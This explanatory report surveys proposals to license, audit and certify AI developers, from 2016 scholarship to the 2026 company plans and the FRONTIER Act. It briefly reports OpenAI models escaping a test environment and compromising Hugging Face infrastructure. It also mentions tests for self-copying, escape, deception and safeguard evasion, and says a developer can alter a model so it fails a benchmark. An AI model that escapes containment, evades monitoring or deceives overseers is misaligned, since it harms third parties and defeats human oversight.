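# Licensing, Auditing and Certifying AI Developers: Proposals for a Dedicated Regulator

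## What licences, certificates and audits are, and where the proposals began

Legal scholars, members of the United States Congress and heads of AI companies have proposed that a dedicated government agency oversee the development of artificial intelligence. In the most extensive version, the agency would license developers, audit them as tax and financial regulators audit people and firms, and certify that AI products meet ethical and safety standards before anyone could sell them. The powers vary between proposals, and few include all three. The terms also vary in meaning. For example, a "licence" can be permission to develop AI at all or approval of one particular model.

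Proponents usually want such an agency because a developer knows things about its product that buyers and the public cannot see. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued that people can judge the benefits and dangers of most products for themselves, but that the most worrying algorithms are opaque, and judging how much good or harm they do takes expertise. Lawsuits and bad publicity correct most faulty products at a tolerable pace, but Tutt expected them to work too slowly for algorithms, whose failures may be rare and severe and whose damage is hard to trace to anyone.

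An incident in July 2026 illustrates the gap between what AI developers know about their systems and what outsiders know. During an internal cybersecurity test, models belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI disclosed the events to the public and to the European Union's AI Office, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts. Most of what outsiders know about what happened inside the test comes from OpenAI itself.

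Creating a regulator does not by itself close the gap in expertise. The legal scholar Matthew Scherer observed in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) that while a technology is young, the researchers building it may be the only people able to assess its risks, and that private employers pay a premium to hire them.

### The tools, applied to one model

Suppose a company starts training a general-purpose model in January. Models of this kind power chatbots and can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Training ends in April, and the company wants to release the model in June.

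Registration would burden the developer least. At some point before June, it would send the agency a file saying who it is, what it has built, and perhaps what data it used and where the model is unreliable. The agency would keep the file and might publish some of it, but it would have no decision to make, so the June date would stand. How much the file reveals is a separate choice. Tutt, borrowing a scheme from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, sorts disclosure by depth, audience and timing. It can range from a cursory summary for a small group of outside experts, possibly after years, to a thorough and immediate account for the public.

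A licence is permission from an agency to do something that a developer may not do without it, and the agency can take it back. The developer needs it before training a model if the law covers training, or before releasing the model if the law covers release. In a 2023 paper quoted by the AI Now Institute, Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested a licence for widely deploying a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of capability at the time), and potentially for developing one.

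In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, writes that a licence excludes anyone who lacks one and imposes duties on its holders. His oldest example of using licences to impose duties is an English act of 1552 that licensed alehouses to control disorder in them. An AI company might have to maintain a testing programme and report accidents for as long as it holds its licence.

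Certification is a formal statement that a product or an organisation meets a stated standard. Under certification, the company would submit the finished model to the agency's tests in April or May and receive a certificate if it passed. The FCC both issues licences and certifies products. It has issued more than three million licences to use the airwaves, and it certifies devices that give off radio signals. Wheeler's favourite was Tickle Me Elmo, a battery-powered toy whose signal the FCC checked without considering who made it or how.

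The law determines whether the company may release its model without a certificate. A rule that forbids release until a regulator has judged the product acceptable is called pre-market approval. The standard example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *The Fall of FDA Review* (Aaron, 2023) explains that Congress has banned all marketing of certain products, including drugs, until the agency has reviewed and approved an application. Under such a rule, the company submits its evidence in April but no longer controls whether it can release the model in June. It must also prove that the product is acceptable. For a self-driving car, Tutt suggested that the proof might be 95 per cent statistical confidence that the software would be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million vehicle miles, a figure he took from American road statistics for 2012. The agency could also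 approve a product for only some uses, such as cruise control on highways, and punish a firm that marketed it for others.

Shortly before June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order asking AI companies to hand over their models for testing up to 30 days before full release. Stanciuc (2026) stresses in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* that the process was voluntary. A bad result in a voluntary test like this gives officials information and an argument against release, but no power to block it.

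An audit is an examination of a developer's claims, records, systems or conduct against a standard, by someone outside the team responsible. An auditor might check test results before the company publishes them, or check a year after release whether the company still does what it promised. Audits also differ in what they examine. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that two California laws of September 2026 define a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, which is largely an examination of how a company runs itself. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the same laws set up a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI systems and models. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest AI companies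 to submit the models themselves to independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Under supervision, the method bank regulators use, examiners stay in continuous contact with a firm and can demand information or changes at any time. They might read an AI developer's safety plans in February, ask in May why its model failed a test, and in August, once the model is in wide use, tell the developer to monitor user accounts more closely.

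Liability needs no new agency. If a model causes damage, the injured person sues and a court decides who pays. Under a negligence rule, the victim has to show that the company was careless. Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that the product caused the harm. Nobody examines the model beforehand, but the company takes care because it fears a lawsuit. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was preparing a bill in the autumn of 2026 that would make technology firms liable for attacks by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

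Older American agencies already use most of these tools, and people who design AI regulators borrow from them freely.

| Existing agency | Tool it lends | How the tool works there |
|---|---|---|
| Tax authority | Returns, selective audits, penalties | Taxpayers report on themselves; the agency examines a small share of the returns and penalises false ones |
| Bank regulators | Supervision | Examiners inspect a bank's books and practices and can order changes |
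| Securities regulator | Self-regulation under oversight | A body that the industry funds writes and enforces rules for brokers, and a government commission oversees it |
| Drug regulator | Pre-market approval | A manufacturer may not sell a new drug until the agency has accepted the evidence for it |
| Aviation regulator | Approval of designs, licences for people | The agency certifies an aircraft design before it enters service, and it licenses pilots |

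### Developer or product, before harm or after

Licences and supervision apply to the developer in most AI proposals, whereas pre-market approval and the kind of certificate Elmo needed apply to the product. A company with ten models would need one licence and ten approvals. The choice also affects which events the regulator can act on. In the Hugging Face case the harm came from an internal test, so a rule that applies only at release might not have covered it, while a licence condition could have covered how the developer runs such tests.

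Sharma (2025) proposes making AI engineering a profession, like medicine, instead of regulating firms or models. Engineers would have a duty to the public that outranks their employer's commercial interest, and they would control the design decisions from which harm arises. She wants to shift attention from remedies for existing products to controls that come before development.

Lawyers call the two kinds of rule *ex ante* (before the event) and *ex post* (after it). Scherer's article has the fullest comparison. An agency can investigate on its own initiative, weigh a technology's benefits along with its risks, and set rules before anyone gets hurt. A court has to wait for a plaintiff, and then it sees only one case and the facts the parties choose to present. Plaintiffs' lawyers pick cases for the money they are likely to bring in, so they may sue over self-driving cars, which everyone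 notices, even if some less visible system is more dangerous. Courts are better than agencies, though, at establishing what happened in a particular accident, partly because each side can force the other to produce its documents.

Acting early is also difficult. A US federal agency that wants to make a rule must prepare an analysis, get clearance from a White House office and invite public comment. Scherer warned that by the time the rule takes effect, the product may have already caused harm or gone out of date. With a new technology, public use may also be the only way to find out which systems are dangerous.

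Tutt trusted the courts less, because he doubted that anyone could say what it means for an algorithm to be negligent and thought that responsibility would often be impossible to trace. If a hiring program rejects too many applicants of one race, the cause might be a programmer's typo, prejudice in the training data or chance, and a judge may be unable to tell which. It may also be unclear whom to blame when one firm wrote the code, another sold the data and a third adapted the result for a purpose neither of the others had imagined.

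### The proposals, 2016 to 2023

Scherer proposed a statute, the Artificial Intelligence Development Act, that would have tied certification to liability. A new agency would certify AI systems as safe based on tests that developers ran and submitted. The agency could not ban systems, so a company could still sell an uncertified one, but it would face strict liability. An injured person could collect full damages from any firm that developed, distributed, sold or operated the uncertified system, and that firm could then try to recover money from the others. For a certified system, the injured person would have to prove negligence. If every firm behind a certified system was insolvent, a fund run by the agency would cover what they could not pay. Developers could also test systems in closed environments, under the agency's rules, without incurring strict liability.

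Congress never created Scherer's agency, but MeriTalk reports a later proposal for a similar bargain. Certification would be entirely optional, and a developer could use it as a shield in a negligence suit.

A year after Scherer, Tutt proposed an agency that, unlike Scherer's, could require the most complex and dangerous algorithms to be approved before sale. The model was the FDA, whose powers had grown in response to drug disasters. The agency would classify algorithms on a scale from programs that follow fixed instructions to systems that can improve themselves, and it would leave the great majority alone. It would also set standards and require disclosure. Congress did not create this agency either, but the label "FDA for AI" caught on. The AI Now Institute lists several later writers who took up the idea, along with opponents such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who thought it would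 lead to technological stagnation.

The idea reached a much larger audience in May 2023, when a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do as king or queen for a day. According to the transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman proposed creating an agency that would license AI projects above "a certain scale of capabilities" and have the power to withdraw the licence. Besides licensing the developer, he wanted each model to pass specific tests before deployment, for instance on whether it could copy itself and escape. Independent experts would audit compliance. He told another senator that he meant the licence for the far more powerful systems he expected later, not for the models of that day.

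The other two witnesses disagreed with him and with each other. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and professor, wanted a safety review like the FDA's before any wide release, and an agency that would monitor products in use and could recall them. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted the law to regulate particular uses of AI, with different rules for different risks, and pointed out that existing regulators had authority in their own fields.

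Altman's advice has changed since then. Stanciuc reported that in June 2026 he was urging Congress to reject any requirement for federal approval before release and to fund more testing at the Department of Commerce instead. That September, OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment and "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

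Four months after the hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Hawley, published a framework for a US AI act. The one-page outline from Blumenthal's office combines most of the tools. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules to guard against industry capture. Victims could also sue. The licence would apply to the developer, and the outline does not provide for separate approval of each model.

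The framework did not become law. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that in September 2026 Blumenthal and Hawley were pressing for a vote on a later bill to set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on a draft that would place a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models. The newer blueprints, including those of Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, combine the same tools differently.

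## The regulators proposed for AI in 2026

Within about five weeks in June and July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating frontier models. During the same weeks, the US government twice intervened to restrict or delay a model's release, without an established procedure for doing so. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* found a good deal of agreement among the three rivals. All three wanted outsiders to test the most powerful models before public release and wanted the United States to set the terms, but they disagreed about who should have the final say. Meanwhile, the White House and Congress were working on their own plans.

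### The AI companies' plans

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes the strictest rules. Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He models his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over the system, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release, or reverse it if the model was already out.

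Axios describes Amodei's proposal as a federal agency that could block releases "from Day 1", but his essay is less definite about the agency. A government body like the FAA could run the tests, or private organisations could if the government authorised and inspected them. Only the power to block releases would have to belong to the government. Amodei would limit that power to the four dangers and add safeguards against political favouritism. His list of proposals does not specify who would pay for the testing.

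Amodei says he did not ask for this sooner because, in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but could not tell what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. The company therefore backed laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, including California's SB 53. The hacking abilities of a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, alarmed officials and business leaders. Amodei thinks the model settled whether the risks were real, and that biological risks may follow soon. He does not extend the argument to products developed with AI's help, such as new drugs, which typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline. There he worries more that regulators will hold up progress than that they will miss a risk.

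In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes a standards body that would start without the power to block anything. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation that polices American brokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI companies would probably provide most of the money, since the body would have to pay for world-class researchers and the computing power for large-scale testing. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he said independent experts would hold the majority on its board, alongside members from industry, government and the open-source community. He wanted the body running before the end of the year.

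Under his plan, a developer would submit a frontier model for testing up to 30 days before release. The testers would check whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, tried to bypass its own safeguards, or showed signs of deceiving people. At first the body would write the tests in consultation with the companies. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass them without making it safer. The body would revise the tests perhaps every three months.

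Under Hassabis's plan, developers would take part voluntarily until the assessment had proved "effective and robust". After that, a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States, wherever it came from and whether or not its developer let people download it. The plan would then amount to pre-market approval, much like Amodei's, but Hassabis sets no date for this change and does not say who would decide when the tests were good enough. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for a voluntary start but said "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Bengio also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the body's standards.

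Hassabis goes further than Amodei by letting his proposed body coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies if the situation became serious enough. He writes that companies and countries are caught in a race, that the technology is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it, and that experts disagree about what will happen. A company that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals, so a shared body might bring about a slowdown that no single company would attempt. Hassabis does not say whether a company could refuse to take part.

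Sam Altman has proposed an international body. At a summit in India in February 2026, he said that the world "may need something like an IAEA", according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries use nuclear power and inspects their facilities to check that they are not diverting material to weapons. In June, AI executives discussed a forum of this kind with heads of government at the G7 summit, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that Altman then used a Financial Times article to propose a body that would set standards, analyse the capabilities and risks of AI, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the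 rules". Its members would be government representatives and independent experts. Altman argued that no single country should dominate AI, although the United States would lead the forum.

The forum would have leverage over its members because a country that broke the rules would risk losing access to frontier models and markets. This threat matters less to a country with strong models of its own, such as China. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which rivals more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the executives' offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and someone can enforce them.

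### The Treasury's plan for a FINRA-like body

Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration before he published his essay. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a similar proposal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would vet AI models and report to the SEC. Wall Street wanted protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and Silicon Valley wanted to know what the government expected of it before a release. The plan would have given both industries a larger part in setting safety standards. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, but President Trump had not yet reviewed it.

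Much was still undecided, including what the regulator would test and who would fund it. Choosing the SEC made legal sense because, as Kahn notes, the law already allows it to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation and oversee their use. But the SEC regulates securities markets, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet sold shares to the public. Bloomberg's sources could not say what role it would play in overseeing AI companies.

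A later draft executive order called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that make state-of-the-art models, according to two people who had seen it. In August, after the administration had circulated the draft internally for some weeks, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the effort had stalled.

Kahn thought such a body might still be the most the administration would accept. It would operate at arm's length from the government, cost taxpayers little and be voluntary at first. His reservations were about FINRA itself, which critics such as Senator Elizabeth Warren accuse of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it.

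### The bills in Congress

The two main House proposals of 2026 would license auditors rather than AI developers.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first proposal in June as a discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have written into law an existing Department of Commerce office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rather than create a new agency, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says large developers would have had to publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks and undergo an audit by an "independent verification organization" licensed by CAISI. Fines would have run to $1 million a day, according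 to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

The draft would also have stopped states, for three years, from regulating the development of AI models. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip a much broader, ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget package, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the narrower draft still drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

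On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill covers only frontier models. It does not set up a separate agency either, but creates an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Department of Commerce, who would write the detailed rules, receive accident reports and license the auditors. One critic, in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, doubts that this official would have the resources CAISI would have had under the earlier draft, and expects an "unprepared, underpowered office".

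One clause would require large developers to register, which comes close to licensing them. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee to cover the cost of registration. The statement would cover only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the clause would give the Under Secretary no power to turn a company away because its models are unsafe. A developer that failed to file would face a penalty of $10,000 a day.

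The bill does impose audits, and the duties grow with the size of the company:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on each new model, including the results of its risk assessments.
- A developer that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and earned more than $50 million, must publish a risk framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it is following it.
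- A developer that has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion must in addition retain one of the licensed verification organisations, which reports at least every six months.

The yearly auditor checks whether a company has kept its own promises, while the licensed verifier judges whether those promises are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The verifier must consider both probability and magnitude, but the bill gives no method for weighing a benefit such as faster medical research against a small chance of a mass poisoning.

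Verifiers would also examine models that a company uses only internally. Developers would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model within 72 hours, a rule that would probably have covered the Hugging Face incident.

The verifier would recommend corrections, the developer would have 14 days to say what it will do about them, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that is enough. A bad report would not stop a release, but if the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

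A first order could last 45 days. A final order could last 90, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding danger again. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order, whereas pre-market approval puts the burden of proof on the developer. Violating an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

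The same part of the bill would also limit the government by making emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026, an export-control order froze Anthropic's strongest models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return. Under the bill, officials who wanted to do this again on safety grounds would have to give written reasons and accept a deadline.

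The bill sets no delay for the emergency power. Registration, risk frameworks and yearly audits would begin a year after the bill became law. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for licensed verification, and the largest developers would have a year from the first licence to engage a verifier. Even if the first licence were issued on the same day as the rules, that deadline would fall about 18 months after enactment.

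Supporters like that the bill leaves so much to the verifiers. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls it the most promising proposal so far because it would not write technical standards into law while the technology and the best ways to test it keep changing. Other parts of the bill are rigid. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power and money but never lower them, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

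The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. Unlike the June draft, it sets no end date for this ban. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as examples of the laws this ban targets.

A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement and standards laboratory. The Senate negotiators' draft would go further than the FRONTIER Act because it includes a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models.

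The House bills had made little progress by the autumn. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed six sponsors, three from each party, and no action since the day the bill was introduced and referred to two committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

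### Calls for stricter rules, and for no new agency

On 16 September twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the leaders of the Senate. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published and signed, they asked Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. They cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts as evidence that companies reveal only what they choose to when disclosure is voluntary. They wanted mandatory, independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally. They also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

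The FRONTIER Act would meet some of the coalition's demands. Its audits are compulsory and extend to internal use. It would partly meet the demand on standards, because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the risk frameworks, but each company would choose its own thresholds for unacceptable danger. On state law, it does the opposite of what the coalition asked. The coalition did not call for a new agency or for licences, and an existing department could meet its demands.

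David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump and was formerly the White House's "AI czar", objects to the idea of a dedicated AI regulator. In August he said that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the state motor-vehicle departments that Americans associate with long waits. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports his two main arguments, that models would have to wait for testing and approval and that the United States would put itself at a disadvantage to China, which would not adopt the same constraints. Fortune responded that many industries thrive under safety regulation. In July, Sacks had been more favorable to Hassabis's proposal, saying that it had merit and was better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly.

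The argument about queues applies to any plan that makes developers wait for a result before releasing a model, so it counts against Amodei's scheme and the mandatory stage of Hassabis's. It has little force against the FRONTIER Act, which lets a developer release a model without waiting for its verifier. The argument about China is harder to answer. Hassabis's rules would cover Chinese models offered in the United States, so American companies would not be at a disadvantage at home, but a Chinese developer could ignore the rules in other countries. Kahn adds that a government would have no reason to submit a model built for its own military, because it would not care about selling the model to Americans.

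| Plan | Who runs it | Who pays | What it examines | Power over releases | When it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Government, with tests by an agency or authorised private bodies | No funder named | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research | Government can block or reverse a release | From the start |
| Hassabis | Standards body with a mostly independent board, under federal oversight | Mostly AI companies | Cyber, biological and other high-risk abilities; deception; evasion of safeguards | None at first; later a model must pass before US deployment | Once the tests prove reliable; no date |
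| Altman | US-led international forum | Open | Capabilities and risks, against shared standards | Can withhold access to models and markets | Open |
| Treasury plan | Independent regulator reporting to the SEC | Undecided in July | Model safety; tests undecided in July | Undecided in July | Draft order stalled in August |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary in the Department of Commerce, with licensed private verifiers | Developers pay auditors and a registration fee | Risk frameworks, company practices and how well safeguards work | Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Emergency power at once; most other duties after a year or more |

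## Who would need a licence

Few of the plans of 2026 would require a developer to get a licence before starting work. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit AI more intelligent than people, proposes three licences. A developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. Data centres and cloud companies would need a compute licence above a capacity of 10¹⁷ operations a second, and would have to check who their customers were. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need an application licence and would have to declare the application's purpose and industry. The limit for data centres is low, since a data centre with exactly that capacity would have to run continuously for more than three years to train a model that needed a training licence.

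### From application to revocation

Under ControlAI's scheme, a developer would apply before training and submit a plan for managing risks, including how to shut the system down. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects governments to reach this point gradually. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs. Later they would have to argue, with evidence, that a run was acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power stations do, and eventually a regulator might have to approve each run. The application would cover the developer's security arrangements, its testing plans and the abilities it expects the model to have. The regulator would have to judge that forecast without testing the model, which would not exist yet.

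Licence conditions could cover testing and security. Belfield proposes that independent evaluators test the model, and that the regulator be able to demand more tests or further training before release. For security, he uses a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 no company had reached the third level, at which a developer could probably defend against criminal gangs and disloyal employees. No company would therefore have qualified for a licence if the regulator had required the top level immediately.

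The bill text in Rep. Trahan's office's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) already lists reportable incidents, although it does not tie the reporting duty to a licence. The list covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

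An agency would also have to find developers who never applied for a licence. Belfield suggests that auditors of the largest data centres receive usage reports and send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late response may mean the chip is being used for an undeclared training run, but it doesn't reveal the content of the work to the auditor.

Developers update their models often, so a licence for a particular model needs a rule for when a change requires a new application. ControlAI proposes automatic approval for a system that is substantially similar to a licensed one and not significantly more capable. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes a different approach that the FDA has been exploring for medical devices. A manufacturer submits a plan for future changes along with the device, and the first approval covers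 limited updates under that plan, but would not cover using the device on a different group of patients.

If a developer breaks the conditions, the agency can suspend or revoke its licence. ControlAI would let a board of experts order the shutdown of a dangerous model. Belfield would stop an uncooperative company from accumulating the advanced chips it needs for training, but leave its existing products running. If hundreds of millions of people use a company's model, revoking the company's licence would hurt them too, so a regulator might hesitate, and a threat to suspend new training would be more believable.

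### Five possible triggers

A licensing law has to specify who must apply. Proposals have mainly used five triggers.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How a developer could stay below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very large models, before training starts | Smaller models with better methods or more time to reason | Leave some operations out of the count |
| Benchmark scores | Capable models of any size | Dangerous abilities the test does not measure | Adjust the model to fail the test |
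| Revenue or spending | Large, established companies | Small firms with strong models | Divide the money between several companies |
| Number of users | Systems on which much of the public relies | Models used only inside a company | Limit sign-ups |
| High-risk use | Tools for hiring, lending or policing | Dangers that arise during training | Sell a general tool and leave its use to the customer |

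Most proposals for frontier models start from training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, gives the main reasons: compute is fairly easy to measure and verify, it closely tracks ability among models of the same type, and a high threshold spares small developers, who cannot afford to reach it.

But training compute has become a less reliable guide to a model's ability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the usual limit. Counting the operations has also become harder. A law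 has to say whether the total includes generating artificial training data or repeating part of a run after a crash, and a developer near the limit would favour whichever answers kept it below. Companies do design products around such limits. Guha and colleagues recount that when the United States banned exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell under the threshold.

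Benchmarks, or standard tests of AI systems, measure ability more directly, and Hassabis would use them to decide which models his standards body covers. An advocacy group's draft law of 2024 would have used a score of 1300 on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, as a threshold. Guha and colleagues warn that a model may score well because its training data included the questions, and that a developer may subtly alter a capable model so that it fails. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one leads to regulation.

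Revenue is easy to check but is a poor guide to what a company is building. The Washington Examiner reported that the House discussion draft of June 2026 covered developers with more than $500 million in revenue. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* objected that a laboratory with rich investors and no sales could have trained frontier models without any obligations under the draft. The FRONTIER Act partly fixes this because its reporting duty does not depend on revenue, but a laboratory that spent billions and earned little would still escape the yearly audit.

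A dollar threshold can also become outdated quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, for the research group Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models only if the computing power to train them cost more than $100 million. If training costs fell at Epoch's rate, a developer could match a $100 million model two years later for about $590,000, far below the threshold.

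That calculation is only an illustration, because Epoch measured the cost of running models, and the cost of training them may fall at a different rate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites a standard estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about threefold a year. Its own estimate, for models from 2023 to 2025, is between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. The threefold rate alone would cut the $100 million to about $11 million in two years, even if the price of computing power stayed the same.

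The compute used by frontier developers grows about fivefold each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). After two years at that rate, a model using one twenty-fifth of the compute of the largest models could still exceed a limit that only the largest had reached two years earlier. A fixed limit can therefore cover unremarkable models because they used a lot of compute. It can also miss a dangerous model that used little.

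Laws differ in how much power they give officials to change the threshold. The European Commission can amend the EU's thresholds itself, while California's SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment, as the Center for Data Innovation notes. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer. Legislators replaced that power with a yearly report of recommendations to the legislature, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The federal government's 2026 testing framework covers models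 that "match or exceed" today's most advanced, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, and sets no numerical threshold.

Requiring licences based on user numbers makes sense if the concern is how many people depend on a system. A 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required dominant platforms, including those offering generative AI, to hold a licence, and defined dominance by monthly users and annual sales. Guha and colleagues argue that a company can launch a transformative product before it has an audience, since OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT.

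A trigger based on use works best where a product has one known purpose, as a medical device does. The FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024. For general-purpose models, such a trigger can cover a wide range of activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected a person's access to work or services. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

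### Licensing the company instead of the model

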